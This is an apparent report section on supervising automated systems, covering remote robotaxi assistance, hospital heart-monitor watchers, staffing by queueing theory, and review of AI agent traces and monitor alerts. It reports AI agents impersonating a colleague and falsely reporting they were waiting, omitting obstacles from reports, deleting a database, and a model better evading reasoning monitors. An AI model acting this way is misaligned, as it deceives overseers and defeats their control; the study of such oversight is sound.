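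The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The stop arms may have been too small on the screen, or hidden. A still image can capture a flashing light at a moment when it is off. The agent may have seen other vehicles driving past and concluded that the bus was no longer loading. Or she may have clicked the wrong button. Each cause would need a different fix, and investigators need to know what was on the agent's screen to work out which one applies.

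The wording of the car's prompt may also have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the answer "No" does not show which the agent was denying.

Wrong advice from remote agents cannot explain all of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The company had recalled its software the month before the incident on East Oltorf Street. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a defect that made cars set off too early after stopping for a bus. Waymo had finished updating its cars by mid-November 2025, two months before the incident. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The number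 of violations that followed a remote agent's answer is not public.

The NTSB is still investigating and has added an incident from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a final report usually takes 12 to 24 months. He also notes that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours and that Waymo refused. Stopping during those hours would have removed the hazard without relying on anyone's view of a bus.

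### A car that did not wait for an answer

On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco acted without waiting for a person, unlike the car in Austin, which waited for someone who then made a mistake. The robotaxi was run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A car with a human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

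The robotaxi sent a crash alert to Cruise's remote center. But Koopman explains that it had misdiagnosed the collision and began to pull over before anyone replied, so the remote staff had no chance to stop it. They also had a poor view of what followed. The law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the company received a 14-second clip within minutes, but it showed only the collision and not the dragging. Footage of the dragging arrived hours later.

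Waiting for a remote operator would have helped only if the operator knew about the woman under the car. Koopman imagines an operator who tells the robotaxi it may pull over and then misses the signs that it is dragging someone. Cameras that point outward may not show the space beneath a car. After a collision, the remote operator has to account for everyone who was near the car before letting it move, which requires video from before the impact as well as the current view.

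The remote response was better after a crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. A Waymo car braked but hit a child near a school, then stopped in its lane almost immediately. The child, who had minor injuries, got up and walked to the curb. The NTSB reported that a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came. The agent, working from Michigan, could not have prevented the collision, but she was useful afterwards, when the car was standing still.

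There is little public evidence on crashes during remote driving. Tesla, which allows remote driving only in rare cases, did not answer Markey's question about crashes in which remote help played a part. It cited trade secrets for the questions it skipped. Motional wrote that it had had no such crashes or near misses.

### Watching heart monitors from another floor

Hospitals have long used distant overseers. Many employ "monitor watchers", who watch patients' heart rhythms on screens and alert a nurse when a rhythm becomes dangerous. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, cites a national survey in which 62% of respondents from hospitals with monitor watchers said the watchers worked away from the patients' unit, mostly elsewhere in the hospital and in a few cases in another building.

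In *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters where the people watching heart monitors sit. They simulated life-threatening heart rhythms on two inpatient units in each of three hospitals, timing the watchers in 62 simulations and the response on the units in 128. Help came faster where the watchers sat on the patients' unit and more slowly when nurses felt busier. The participants' experience made no difference.

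A heart trace loses little when sent to another floor, so the remote watchers probably saw the problem about as well as watchers on the unit would have. The delay more likely came from reaching someone at the bedside. Units also responded faster when an intermediary passed the alarm from the watcher to the nurse than when the watcher contacted the nurse directly, which supports this reading. The intermediary may have been easier to reach and known which nurse was free, saving more time than the extra step added. Segall and colleagues caution that they could not fully separate these factors from other differences between the hospitals.

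Off-site watchers can do well if the signal contains the information they need. The Cleveland Clinic monitored patients on 61 nursing units from an off-site central station. In 79% of cases where staff called an emergency team to a patient, the station had detected a change in heart rate or rhythm in the hour before the call, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Standardized cardiac telemetry with off-site central monitoring helps outcomes*. The hospital did not compare this result with that of watchers on the units.

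### Overseers who see only a trace

The overseer of an AI agent may sit at the same computer and still be remote, because she sees the agent's work through a trace, a record of its steps that usually includes screenshots and summaries written by the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in these traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

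In the first study, participants gave tasks to a web-browsing agent and checked the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Another participant asked for a pizza and added two side dishes. The log recorded three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

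The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text describing the result with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listing the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. People who missed errors often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants took longest with the specification, and the three designs were tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

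For the third study, the researchers built the specification into a full trace and tested it against the ordinary trace with 12 new people. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new design, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each design, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

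When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new design (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement raised their confidence. The researchers had made these by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a check mark.

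The numbers are small, and participants who could open a browser and redo the task had an advantage over most people who supervise agents at work. But an overseer can't catch the machine's mistake from a summary that repeats it. The school bus question had a similar weakness, because the car's software determined the question and the human agent answered only that.

### What to put in front of the overseer

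The overseer should see the raw evidence beside the machine's summary of it. This would be the shopping cart for the pizza order, and for a robotaxi, current video from several directions, with sound and an on-screen clock so she can tell if the image has frozen. Raw evidence takes longer to read than a summary, so the display should link directly to the relevant part. Participants in the trace studies valued such links.

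The overseer also needs recent history. A replay of the 20 seconds before the request would have shown the agent in Michigan that the car had stopped for the bus, and would have shown the flashing lights in both states. For an AI agent, the history should include what it looked for and did not find, which participants asked for. A note that the child's price was an estimate would have warned the three people who didn't notice that it was.

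The question should be open enough for the overseer to contradict the machine. An overseer who is asked "What is the vehicle ahead, and what are its lights and stop arms doing?" has to describe the scene. If she answers "school bus, arms out", the car can apply the traffic rule itself. Answering takes longer than clicking "No", but the car is stopped while it waits.

Finally, she needs to be able to answer "unsure", and the system should stay stopped when she does. Suppose that waiting for a bus whose signals are off costs 1 unit, and that passing a bus whose signals are on costs 1,000. If p is the chance that the signals are on, the car should go only if the expected cost of going is lower than that of waiting:

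1,000 × p < 1 × (1 − p), which means p < 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

An agent who is 99% sure that the signals are off should therefore keep the car where it is. But if she could only answer "yes" or "no", she would probably click "no", since that is what she believes.

These repairs are inferred from how the failures happened, and companies have not yet published trials of them on robotaxis. An answer of "unsure" also causes delay because someone has to take a second look, and waiting cars can block a street, as many of Waymo's did during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. A company that wants its agents to answer "unsure" when they are must not penalize them for slowness. Waymo measures its agents by handling time as well as correctness.

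## Deciding how many systems a shared team can supervise

The warehouse operator took 165 seconds to stop the robot at the shelving, 90 of them because she was busy with another robot when the alert came. A company can shorten this wait by giving each operator fewer robots or by letting several operators share the work. But it also has a financial reason to give each operator more robots, since an operator who manages 40 machines costs half as much per machine as one who manages 20.

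### How many machines one person can manage

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can manage the fan-out. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed estimating it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to set it right again. In its usual form, the estimate is

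fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot runs for 19 minutes by itself and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is 19/1 + 1 = 20. While one robot runs alone, the operator can help 19 others for a minute each.

This is a ceiling. The operator reaches it only if the robots need help strictly one after another, and if she never takes a break or needs a moment to work out what the next robot is doing. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied people supervising several simulated drones, added the time that a machine spends waiting:

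fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs time to reorient herself, or has not noticed that it needs attention. If the robot in the example waits an average of 1 minute, its fan-out falls from 20 to 19/2 + 1 = 10.5. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that counting the waits lowered estimated capacity by up to 67%, and that lost situation awareness caused most of the waiting. Even when the drones were so automated that the operator handled only exceptions, estimated capacity fell by 36%.

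Better machines raise the fan-out because they need help less often. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that Woowa Brothers, which runs delivery robots in Seoul, went from two or three robots per operator to more than 20 in two years. Over the same period, interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth. If deliveries and interventions each take as long as before, that drop should raise a fan-out of two or three to between 16 and 24, which is consistent with the reported increase.

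The same robots cover 99.2% of their distance without help, but one operator could manage fewer than the 125 robots that the remaining 0.8% implies. A robot stuck at a curb covers no distance while she works out how to free it, so each robot takes more than 0.8% of her time. She also needs some idle time, because several robots can get stuck at once.

### Why sharing a team shortens the wait

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the cost of requests that overlap. In its simplest model, requests arrive independently of one another at random moments. Handling times vary too, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If one assistant is busy for a share ρ of her time, a request waits on average

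ρ / (1 − ρ) service times

before she starts on it, where a service time is the average time she takes to handle one. At 70% busy, this is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 service times. If she takes a minute per request, the average wait is 2 minutes and 20 seconds. At 90% busy, it is 9 minutes.

If ten assistants share ten times as many requests, each is still busy 70% of the time, but the average wait drops to about 0.07 service times, or 4 seconds. A request waits only if all ten are busy when it arrives, which happens to 22% of requests, and then it goes to whichever assistant finishes first. With ten separate lines, requests could be waiting for one assistant while another was idle.

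For an urgent hazard, the chance of a long wait matters more than the average wait. The warehouse operator had 3 minutes to deal with an overheating battery. The battery's alarm sounds within 5 seconds, whereas the dashboard took 20 seconds to flag the robot at the shelving. The steps other than waiting therefore take 60 seconds for the battery instead of 75, so the alarm can wait up to 2 minutes. If requests take a minute each and a single assistant is busy 70% of the time, 38% of requests would wait longer than 2 minutes. With the team of ten, about one in 1,800 would.

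Pooled oversight can therefore be safer than giving each person her own machines, and it also lets a company cut staff. When ten assistants are each busy 90% of the time, the average wait is still only 0.67 service times, less than a third of the wait for the lone assistant who is busy 70% of the time. Cutting staff reduces the team's idle time, which is harmless as long as the requests are independent.

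### Staffing for highway merges

Some requests cannot wait at all. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, considered driverless cars joining a highway. A remote supervisor takes over a car if it and a vehicle already on the highway could both reach the merge point within a few seconds. If no supervisor is free at that moment, the car merges unsupervised. The share of merges to which this happens is

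P = (aᵏ / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Here k is the number of supervisors, and a is the average number of merges that would be under way at once if every merge got a supervisor. Telephone engineers have long used this formula to decide how many lines an exchange needs.

With a = 7, ten supervisors leave 7.9% of the merges unsupervised, and it takes 17 to bring the share below 0.1%. With ten times the traffic (a = 70), a single team needs 95 supervisors to meet the same standard, while ten separate teams would need 170 in total.

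*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) applies the model to traffic data, simulating one Wednesday in August 2018 at 1,097 merge points on interstate highways in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. The remote team needed over 99% fewer people than a scheme with a supervisor in every vehicle, and combining the counties helped further. Cooperation between cars helped most. When driverless cars already on the highway changed lanes to make room, reliability improved by an average of 3.67 orders of magnitude (roughly 4,700 times) because fewer merges needed a person.

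The 99% figure depends on several assumptions. The formula treats each car's need for supervision as independent of the other cars'. The simulation covers only merges on an ordinary weekday, without a storm or a major road closure. The cars have to recognize a risky merge in advance, and the supervisor has to take over at highway speed and drive as well as an attentive person in the car would. The 2021 model allowed 5 to 8 seconds for the takeover. If that is too short for a remote supervisor to take over safely, as the research cited in *Introducing ROADS* indicates, supervisors could not do the job well even if the calculation gave the right number of them.

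### When one event produces many requests

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, dropped the assumption that requests come one at a time. They had in mind a service called look-ahead assistance, in which a car approaching something it may not be able to resolve sends its data ahead to a support center. Software simulates ways the scene could develop and gives each version to a different assistant, who chooses or draws a path. The car arrives with a set of answers and uses them to decide what to do. The center can also give the same version to several people to guard against mistakes. Larger batches of requests make the car safer because they cover more possibilities, but they also make the center harder to staff.

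Batches reduce the benefit of pooling. Suppose that an average of 100 tasks are in progress at a center. If they arrive independently, the standard deviation of that number is 10, and a team of 130 has three standard deviations of room. If the same tasks arrive in batches of 20, the standard deviation is about 32, and the same margin requires 197 people. (Both figures assume exponential handling times and no waiting.)

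A larger center doesn't solve this if its batches grow along with it. Daw and colleagues proved that as the batch size and the team grow in proportion, the workload comes to follow a pattern of jumping when each batch arrives and then falling as the team works through it. Doubling both leaves the jumps the same size relative to the team. They still found remote centers substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

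In the model, each batch comes from one car. A power failure, a flood or a faulty software update can produce a similar batch from hundreds of cars at once. The following example uses invented numbers.

Fifty assistants handle one request a minute each, so the team can answer 50 a minute. When requests arrive independently at the normal rate of 30 a minute, fewer than one in 1,000 has to wait, and the team looks overstaffed. Then a power failure raises arrivals to 80 a minute for 20 minutes.

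| Minutes since the power failed | Backlog | Wait for a vehicle that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 300 | 6 minutes |
| 20 (arrivals return to 30 a minute) | 600 | 12 minutes |
| 35 | 300 | 6 minutes |
| 50 | 0 | None |

The backlog grows by 80 − 50 = 30 requests a minute and reaches 600. The last vehicle to ask during the surge waits 600/50 = 12 minutes. Once the surge ends, the backlog shrinks by only 50 − 30 = 20 requests a minute, so clearing it takes another 30 minutes. The 2,500 requests that arrive during those 50 minutes wait an average of 6 minutes each. The surge would be hard to see in daily figures, because it raises the team's workload for the whole day from 60% of capacity to only 61%.

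A real surge could easily be worse, because stalled cars block other cars, which then request help too, and operators take longer to judge a crowded scene. If each request takes 75 seconds instead of 60, the team can answer only 40 a minute. The backlog then peaks at 800, the vehicle at the back of the line waits 20 minutes, and clearing the line takes another 80 minutes.

The company would need 80 assistants to prevent any backlog by staffing alone, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Cutting off the extra requests is cheaper. If the company recognizes the power failure after five minutes and the cars stop sending requests about it, the backlog peaks at 150 requests and no wait exceeds 3 minutes.

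### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described what happened to its robotaxis in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses them to carry passengers.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first sends a remote assistance agent a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

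They also worked for the first few hours of this outage. Traffic lights began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars added to the congestion as they waited for replies at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

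Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of nearly two per vehicle. The commission defines these as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, is a count of stops, not vehicles.

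Waymo added that some of the stops were caused by heavy traffic, erratic drivers or other stationary vehicles, not dark traffic lights. The company cannot be sure that a car needed help without an expert review of each stop. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 by SFCTA's count.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If they had sent a request at every one, evenly spread over 11 hours, the agents would have received about 11 requests a minute. Waymo has since said that about 70 agents are on duty at a time. If each request took a minute, a team of that size could easily handle that load, even while helping cars in other cities. The average load therefore cannot explain the backlog. The requests must have been bunched together, taken much longer than a minute each, or been added to many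 requests about other things. Waymo described a "concentrated spike" but did not publish the number of requests per minute.

The blackout overloaded not only the agents but also a second shared team, which answered Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city used the hotline to get help when a car was in the way. San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management called it 31 times, and one department employee spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, contrasted this with the 30 seconds that he said the law requires. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly.

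The delays did harm because a stopped car can block a road. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cars that first responders had moved. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the emergency department, told the hearing that city crews had moved many.

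At the hearing, Waymo apologized and took responsibility for the poor communication, but it declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Outsiders would need that number to compare Waymo's response delay with the time to harm.

Waymo has made two changes that resemble the cheaper remedy in the invented example. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Waymo has also begun sorting operational problems by priority and giving hotline staff more training. On December 20, service was suspended 55 minutes after the surge began, so an early alert could have made a large difference.

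Asking agents fewer questions makes the cars less safe if the answers were preventing mistakes, because no human checks the decision when a car decides for itself. How much protection is lost depends on how often agents used to answer that it was not safe to go, which Waymo did not report in its accounts of the blackout. If agents almost always answered "go", the confirmations added little safety and caused a great deal of congestion in the city.

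Fleet growth also helps to explain why a precaution that had worked before failed this time. Independent requests become easier to handle as a fleet and its team grow together, but a blackout causes every car in the area to send a request about the same problem. Waymo had far more cars on the road than when it introduced the confirmations, and it said it was "refining them to match our current scale".

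### Watching 48 patients at once

Waymo's agents respond when a car requests help, but hospital monitor watchers often have to find the emergency themselves among the heart traces on their screens. Adding patients can therefore slow them down even when no other patient is waiting for attention. A watcher who checks one trace a second, with no alarm to guide her, would take an average of 8 seconds to reach the abnormal one among 16 patients and 24 seconds among 48.

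*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (Segall and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized trial in which 42 technicians and nurses each watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a four-hour simulation. The heart traces came from real patients. Participants also documented events and reported them by phone, as they do in their normal work. During the session, one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood.

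The more patients people monitored, the longer they took to report it. The researchers had set a goal of less than 20 seconds, and participants with 48 patients missed it significantly more often than those in any other group. They also did worse on their other tasks.

Because the trial randomly assigned how many patients each person watched, the extra load very likely slowed people down. The trial is less useful for setting a limit. Each group had only eight or nine people, and each person faced a single cardiac emergency, so the results cannot show that 40 patients are safe.

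At the Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group, each technician in the off-site monitoring unit watched up to 48 patients, Cardiovascular Business reported. That load had the worst results in the trial. Lead technicians supervised, and nurses shared responsibility. The unit covered patients who were not critically ill at four hospitals. Technicians could phone the bedside nurse or, if a patient seemed close to cardiac arrest, alert the hospital's emergency team directly.

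Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* reports that staff called an emergency team to 3,243 patients in the first 13 months. Only 979 of them had a change in heart rate or rhythm within the previous hour. The unit's 79% detection rate covers only those patients (772 of 979). The other 2,264 had no such change for a technician to catch.

The unit also warned emergency teams directly about 105 patients. Of these, 27 later had a cardiac arrest, and the teams resuscitated 25. About one direct warning in four preceded an arrest, a high proportion for hospital monitoring. In earlier studies of on-site monitoring, over 90% of alarms had no immediate clinical relevance, according to Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016).

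These results are compatible with the trial's. The Cleveland Clinic counted warnings given in the hour before an emergency call, while the trial tested whether people could report within 20 seconds that a heart had stopped pumping. A technician watching 48 patients may notice a gradual decline in time but respond too slowly to a sudden arrest.

The Cleveland study cannot show that the central unit made patients safer. It compared 13 months with the unit to the 13 months before, but the hospitals also started requiring doctors to choose a reason for monitoring from a standard list at the same time. This requirement reduced the weekly number of monitored patients by 15.5%, so any improvement could have come from having fewer low-risk patients on the screens.

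Cardiac arrests fell from 126 to 122, but chance could easily produce a difference of about 15 between two such periods. Nobody varied the number of patients per technician. The Clinic compared its 93% resuscitation success rate with a national survival rate of about 24%, but the 93% comes from 27 patients whose emergency teams had advance warning. The findings support the more modest conclusion that arrests did not increase when the hospitals moved monitoring to a shared off-site team.

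The number of patients is also a crude measure of a technician's workload. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* covers 72,199 monitoring orders at the Cleveland Clinic. Staff called the emergency team during 3.7% of all orders, but during only 1.3% of those for patients recovering from heart surgery. At these rates, a technician watching 48 typical patients can expect about 1.8 emergencies while the orders last, and one watching 48 heart surgery patients can expect about 0.6.

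How many systems a person can supervise also depends on their other duties. AHRQ PSNet notes that in some smaller hospitals, intensive care nurses watch the monitors of patients on other units while caring for their own critically ill patients. These nurses may be unavailable for several minutes, even if they have only a few extra monitors to watch.

The Cleveland Clinic has since doubled the number of patients per technician, according to The Hospitalist. If the number was 48 before, a technician may now watch up to 96, twice the highest load in the randomized trial. The Clinic reports better outcomes and says its notification rate rose from 79% to 84% after the study, though other improvements to the system could have offset the effect of the heavier load.

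### Choosing the size of the team

A planner can start by calculating the longest time a request can safely wait. This is the shortest time to harm among the hazards the team is supposed to stop, minus every part of the response delay except waiting. For the warehouse battery, it is 2 minutes. The planner then chooses a team large enough that almost no request waits longer than this on a normal day, using handling times recorded during the busiest hour instead of a daily average.

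Next she lists the single events that could make many machines need help at once, such as a power failure, a storm, a network fault or a bad software update. For each one she estimates the number of requests and calculates how long the last machine would wait. This calculation will usually give a much larger team than the first. Few companies will pay for that many idle people, so most will need some other way to shorten the wait.

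One option is to answer urgent requests first. In the invented surge, 50 assistants together finish a request every 1.2 seconds, so a request moved to the front of the queue waits about a second instead of 12 minutes. This works only if urgent requests are few and the system can identify them. A robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic light may not detect an ambulance stuck behind it, so people outside the car need a contact line, with its own staff, to raise the car's priority.

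Another option is to limit how many machines one event can affect. If 50 assistants each handle one request a minute and no car may wait more than 5 minutes, the team can handle a burst of 250 requests. The company could keep no more than 250 cars in any area that depends on a single substation, or stop sending new cars there as soon as the queue begins to grow.

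## Getting rare hazards noticed

A team of the right size has someone free when a request arrives, but some hazards produce no request. A robot that is clipping shelving may report nothing unusual while its operator has 40 other camera feeds to watch, so she has to find the fault without an alert.

In escalation, the system itself or an automatic monitor refers an event to a person. Both miss some hazards, as does a person who searches for hazards unprompted.

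### Errors the system does not report

Like a Waymo car, an AI agent can ask for help only with problems it has detected, so it sends no request if it has misunderstood its task.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, so anyone who read only those reports would have blamed a slow colleague.

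A study of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems found that in 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Agents or other parts of the system flagged a deviation in only 31% of runs, so an overseer who relied on flags would have had no warning of more than two-thirds of the failures. The typical error occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, so a person reading the full record would have had plenty of time to find it. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how many false alarms agents would raise if they flagged deviations more often.

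An agent may also detect a problem and leave it out of its report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new models did worse than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests, more often failing to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays from OpenAI's safety documentation that the models performed about as well as their predecessor on most other tests of whether they behave as intended.

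If an agent skips some tests because their data file is missing and then reports "all tests pass", the overseer cannot tell from the report that any were skipped. A company can require every report to list the steps the agent could not complete. An agent that fails to mention an obstacle may also leave it off this list, so the company can also have software compare the report with the raw log of actions, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

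### Escalating when the agent is unsure

Some companies ask the agent how confident it is and send the doubtful cases to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level. Verdicts at or above a chosen threshold went through, and the rest would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

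R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases that go through without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Chatrath and colleagues assumed h was 90%. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, requiring 95% confidence that reliability was at least 76%.

Two systems that were almost equally accurate by themselves needed very different amounts of review:

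| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy of verdicts that nobody reviewed | 78% | 84% |
| Lowest reviewer success that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The fourth row follows from the formula. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better predicted which of its verdicts were wrong. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well a system ranked its own answers, so a buyer cannot use accuracy to infer how well a system does this.

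Even with Sonnet 5, about 14 verdicts in 100 would still be wrong after review, and about 11 of those would be confident errors that no clinician saw. Some systems were too confident for the method to work well. The Gemini models gave a confidence of 100% in up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case.

The exact percentages depend on the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3 did and was equally accurate, but it needed nearly twice as much review because its available thresholds happened to overshoot the target. The 90% success rate is also uncertain, because clinicians would receive the cases that the systems found hardest and might do worse on them than on average ones.

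### Why most alerts are false

An automatic monitor can flag an action about which the agent has no doubts. But when hazards are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is hazardous, and that the monitor flags 95% of hazardous actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it flags

- 95 of the 100 hazardous actions, and
- 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

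Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or about one in 106, are for real hazards. At two minutes per alert, the overseers would spend three and a half hours on alerts for every real hazard.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this, because there would still be about 100 false alerts for each real one. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would make about one alert in 12 real. Alternatively, a second monitor with the original error rates could check only the flagged actions. It would pass on 90 real hazards and 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the alerts would be real, but the two monitors together would miss five more hazards than the first alone. This assumes that the monitors err independently, which is unlikely if both run on the same AI model.

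AI companies already filter alerts in this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' published figures on the agents they use internally. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. AI systems filter and summarize these, and people read about 50 of them. OpenAI's reports imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs reached the escalation stage.

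If one flag in 106 were real, as in the invented example, Anthropic's weekly flags would include about 940 real hazards, and a random sample of 50 flags would include about 0.5 on average. The actual 50 are not chosen at random, and many flags may concern trivial matters, so whether a serious case reaches a person depends mostly on how well the AI filter ranks the flags. Pistillo and colleagues list this filtering as one of the ways human oversight is weakening.

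A monitor's detection rate can also fall when the company changes the monitored model. Mowshowitz reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. He thinks a monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some sabotage attempts "for now".

### What a random sample catches

Random review can reveal kinds of error that no alarm covers, because nobody has to define the hazard in advance. But it is poor at catching single events. If people review a random 2% of an agent's actions, they have a 2% chance of seeing any particular bad action.

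Random review is much more likely to catch a fault that repeats. If reviewers sample 2% of actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of n bad actions is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50% at 35 bad actions and 95% at 149. The agent that wrote five wrong customer records a minute would produce 149 in half an hour, so the sample would very probably include one, though the damage would continue until somebody read it. The same sample would have had only a 2% chance of including the single command that deleted PocketOS's database.

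Reviewers can guard against single disasters with less review time by choosing which actions to check according to their consequences. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible. The table applies that share to an invented company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day, assuming each review takes one minute.

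| What people review | Hours a day | Chance that one irreversible mistake reaches a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,667 | 100% |
| A random 2% | 33 | 2% |
| Alerts from the monitor described above | 17 | 95% |
| Every irreversible action | 13 | 100%, if the company recognizes them all |

The condition in the last row matters because Claude estimated the 0.8% from single actions, often without information about what the customer's wider system did with them. An agent's own description of an action is no more reliable. The agent at PocketOS apparently treated its deletion as a repair. A rule that holds every command to delete storage, whatever reason the agent gives, would have caught it. Reviewers also have to see such actions before the agent carries them out.

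### Watching for something that seldom happens

An overseer can still miss an action that appears on her screen. During the Second World War, radar operators on long patrols were missing signs of submarines, and the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, to investigate. He built a blank clock face with a pointer that jumped one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular moments, the pointer jumped two steps, and the person watching had to press a key.

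In experiments Mackworth published in 1948, people missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. People did not get worse if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if they learned after each signal whether they had caught it.

Later experiments have reproduced this decline many times, but researchers disagree about its cause. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek (2016) argued that people may become less willing to report a signal as they learn how rare it is, rather than less able to see it. Peter Hancock (2013) argued that experimenters partly create the effect by making people stare at dull displays that they did not choose and do not care about. That is a fair criticism of the experiments, but the problem remains for employers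 because many overseers have jobs like this.

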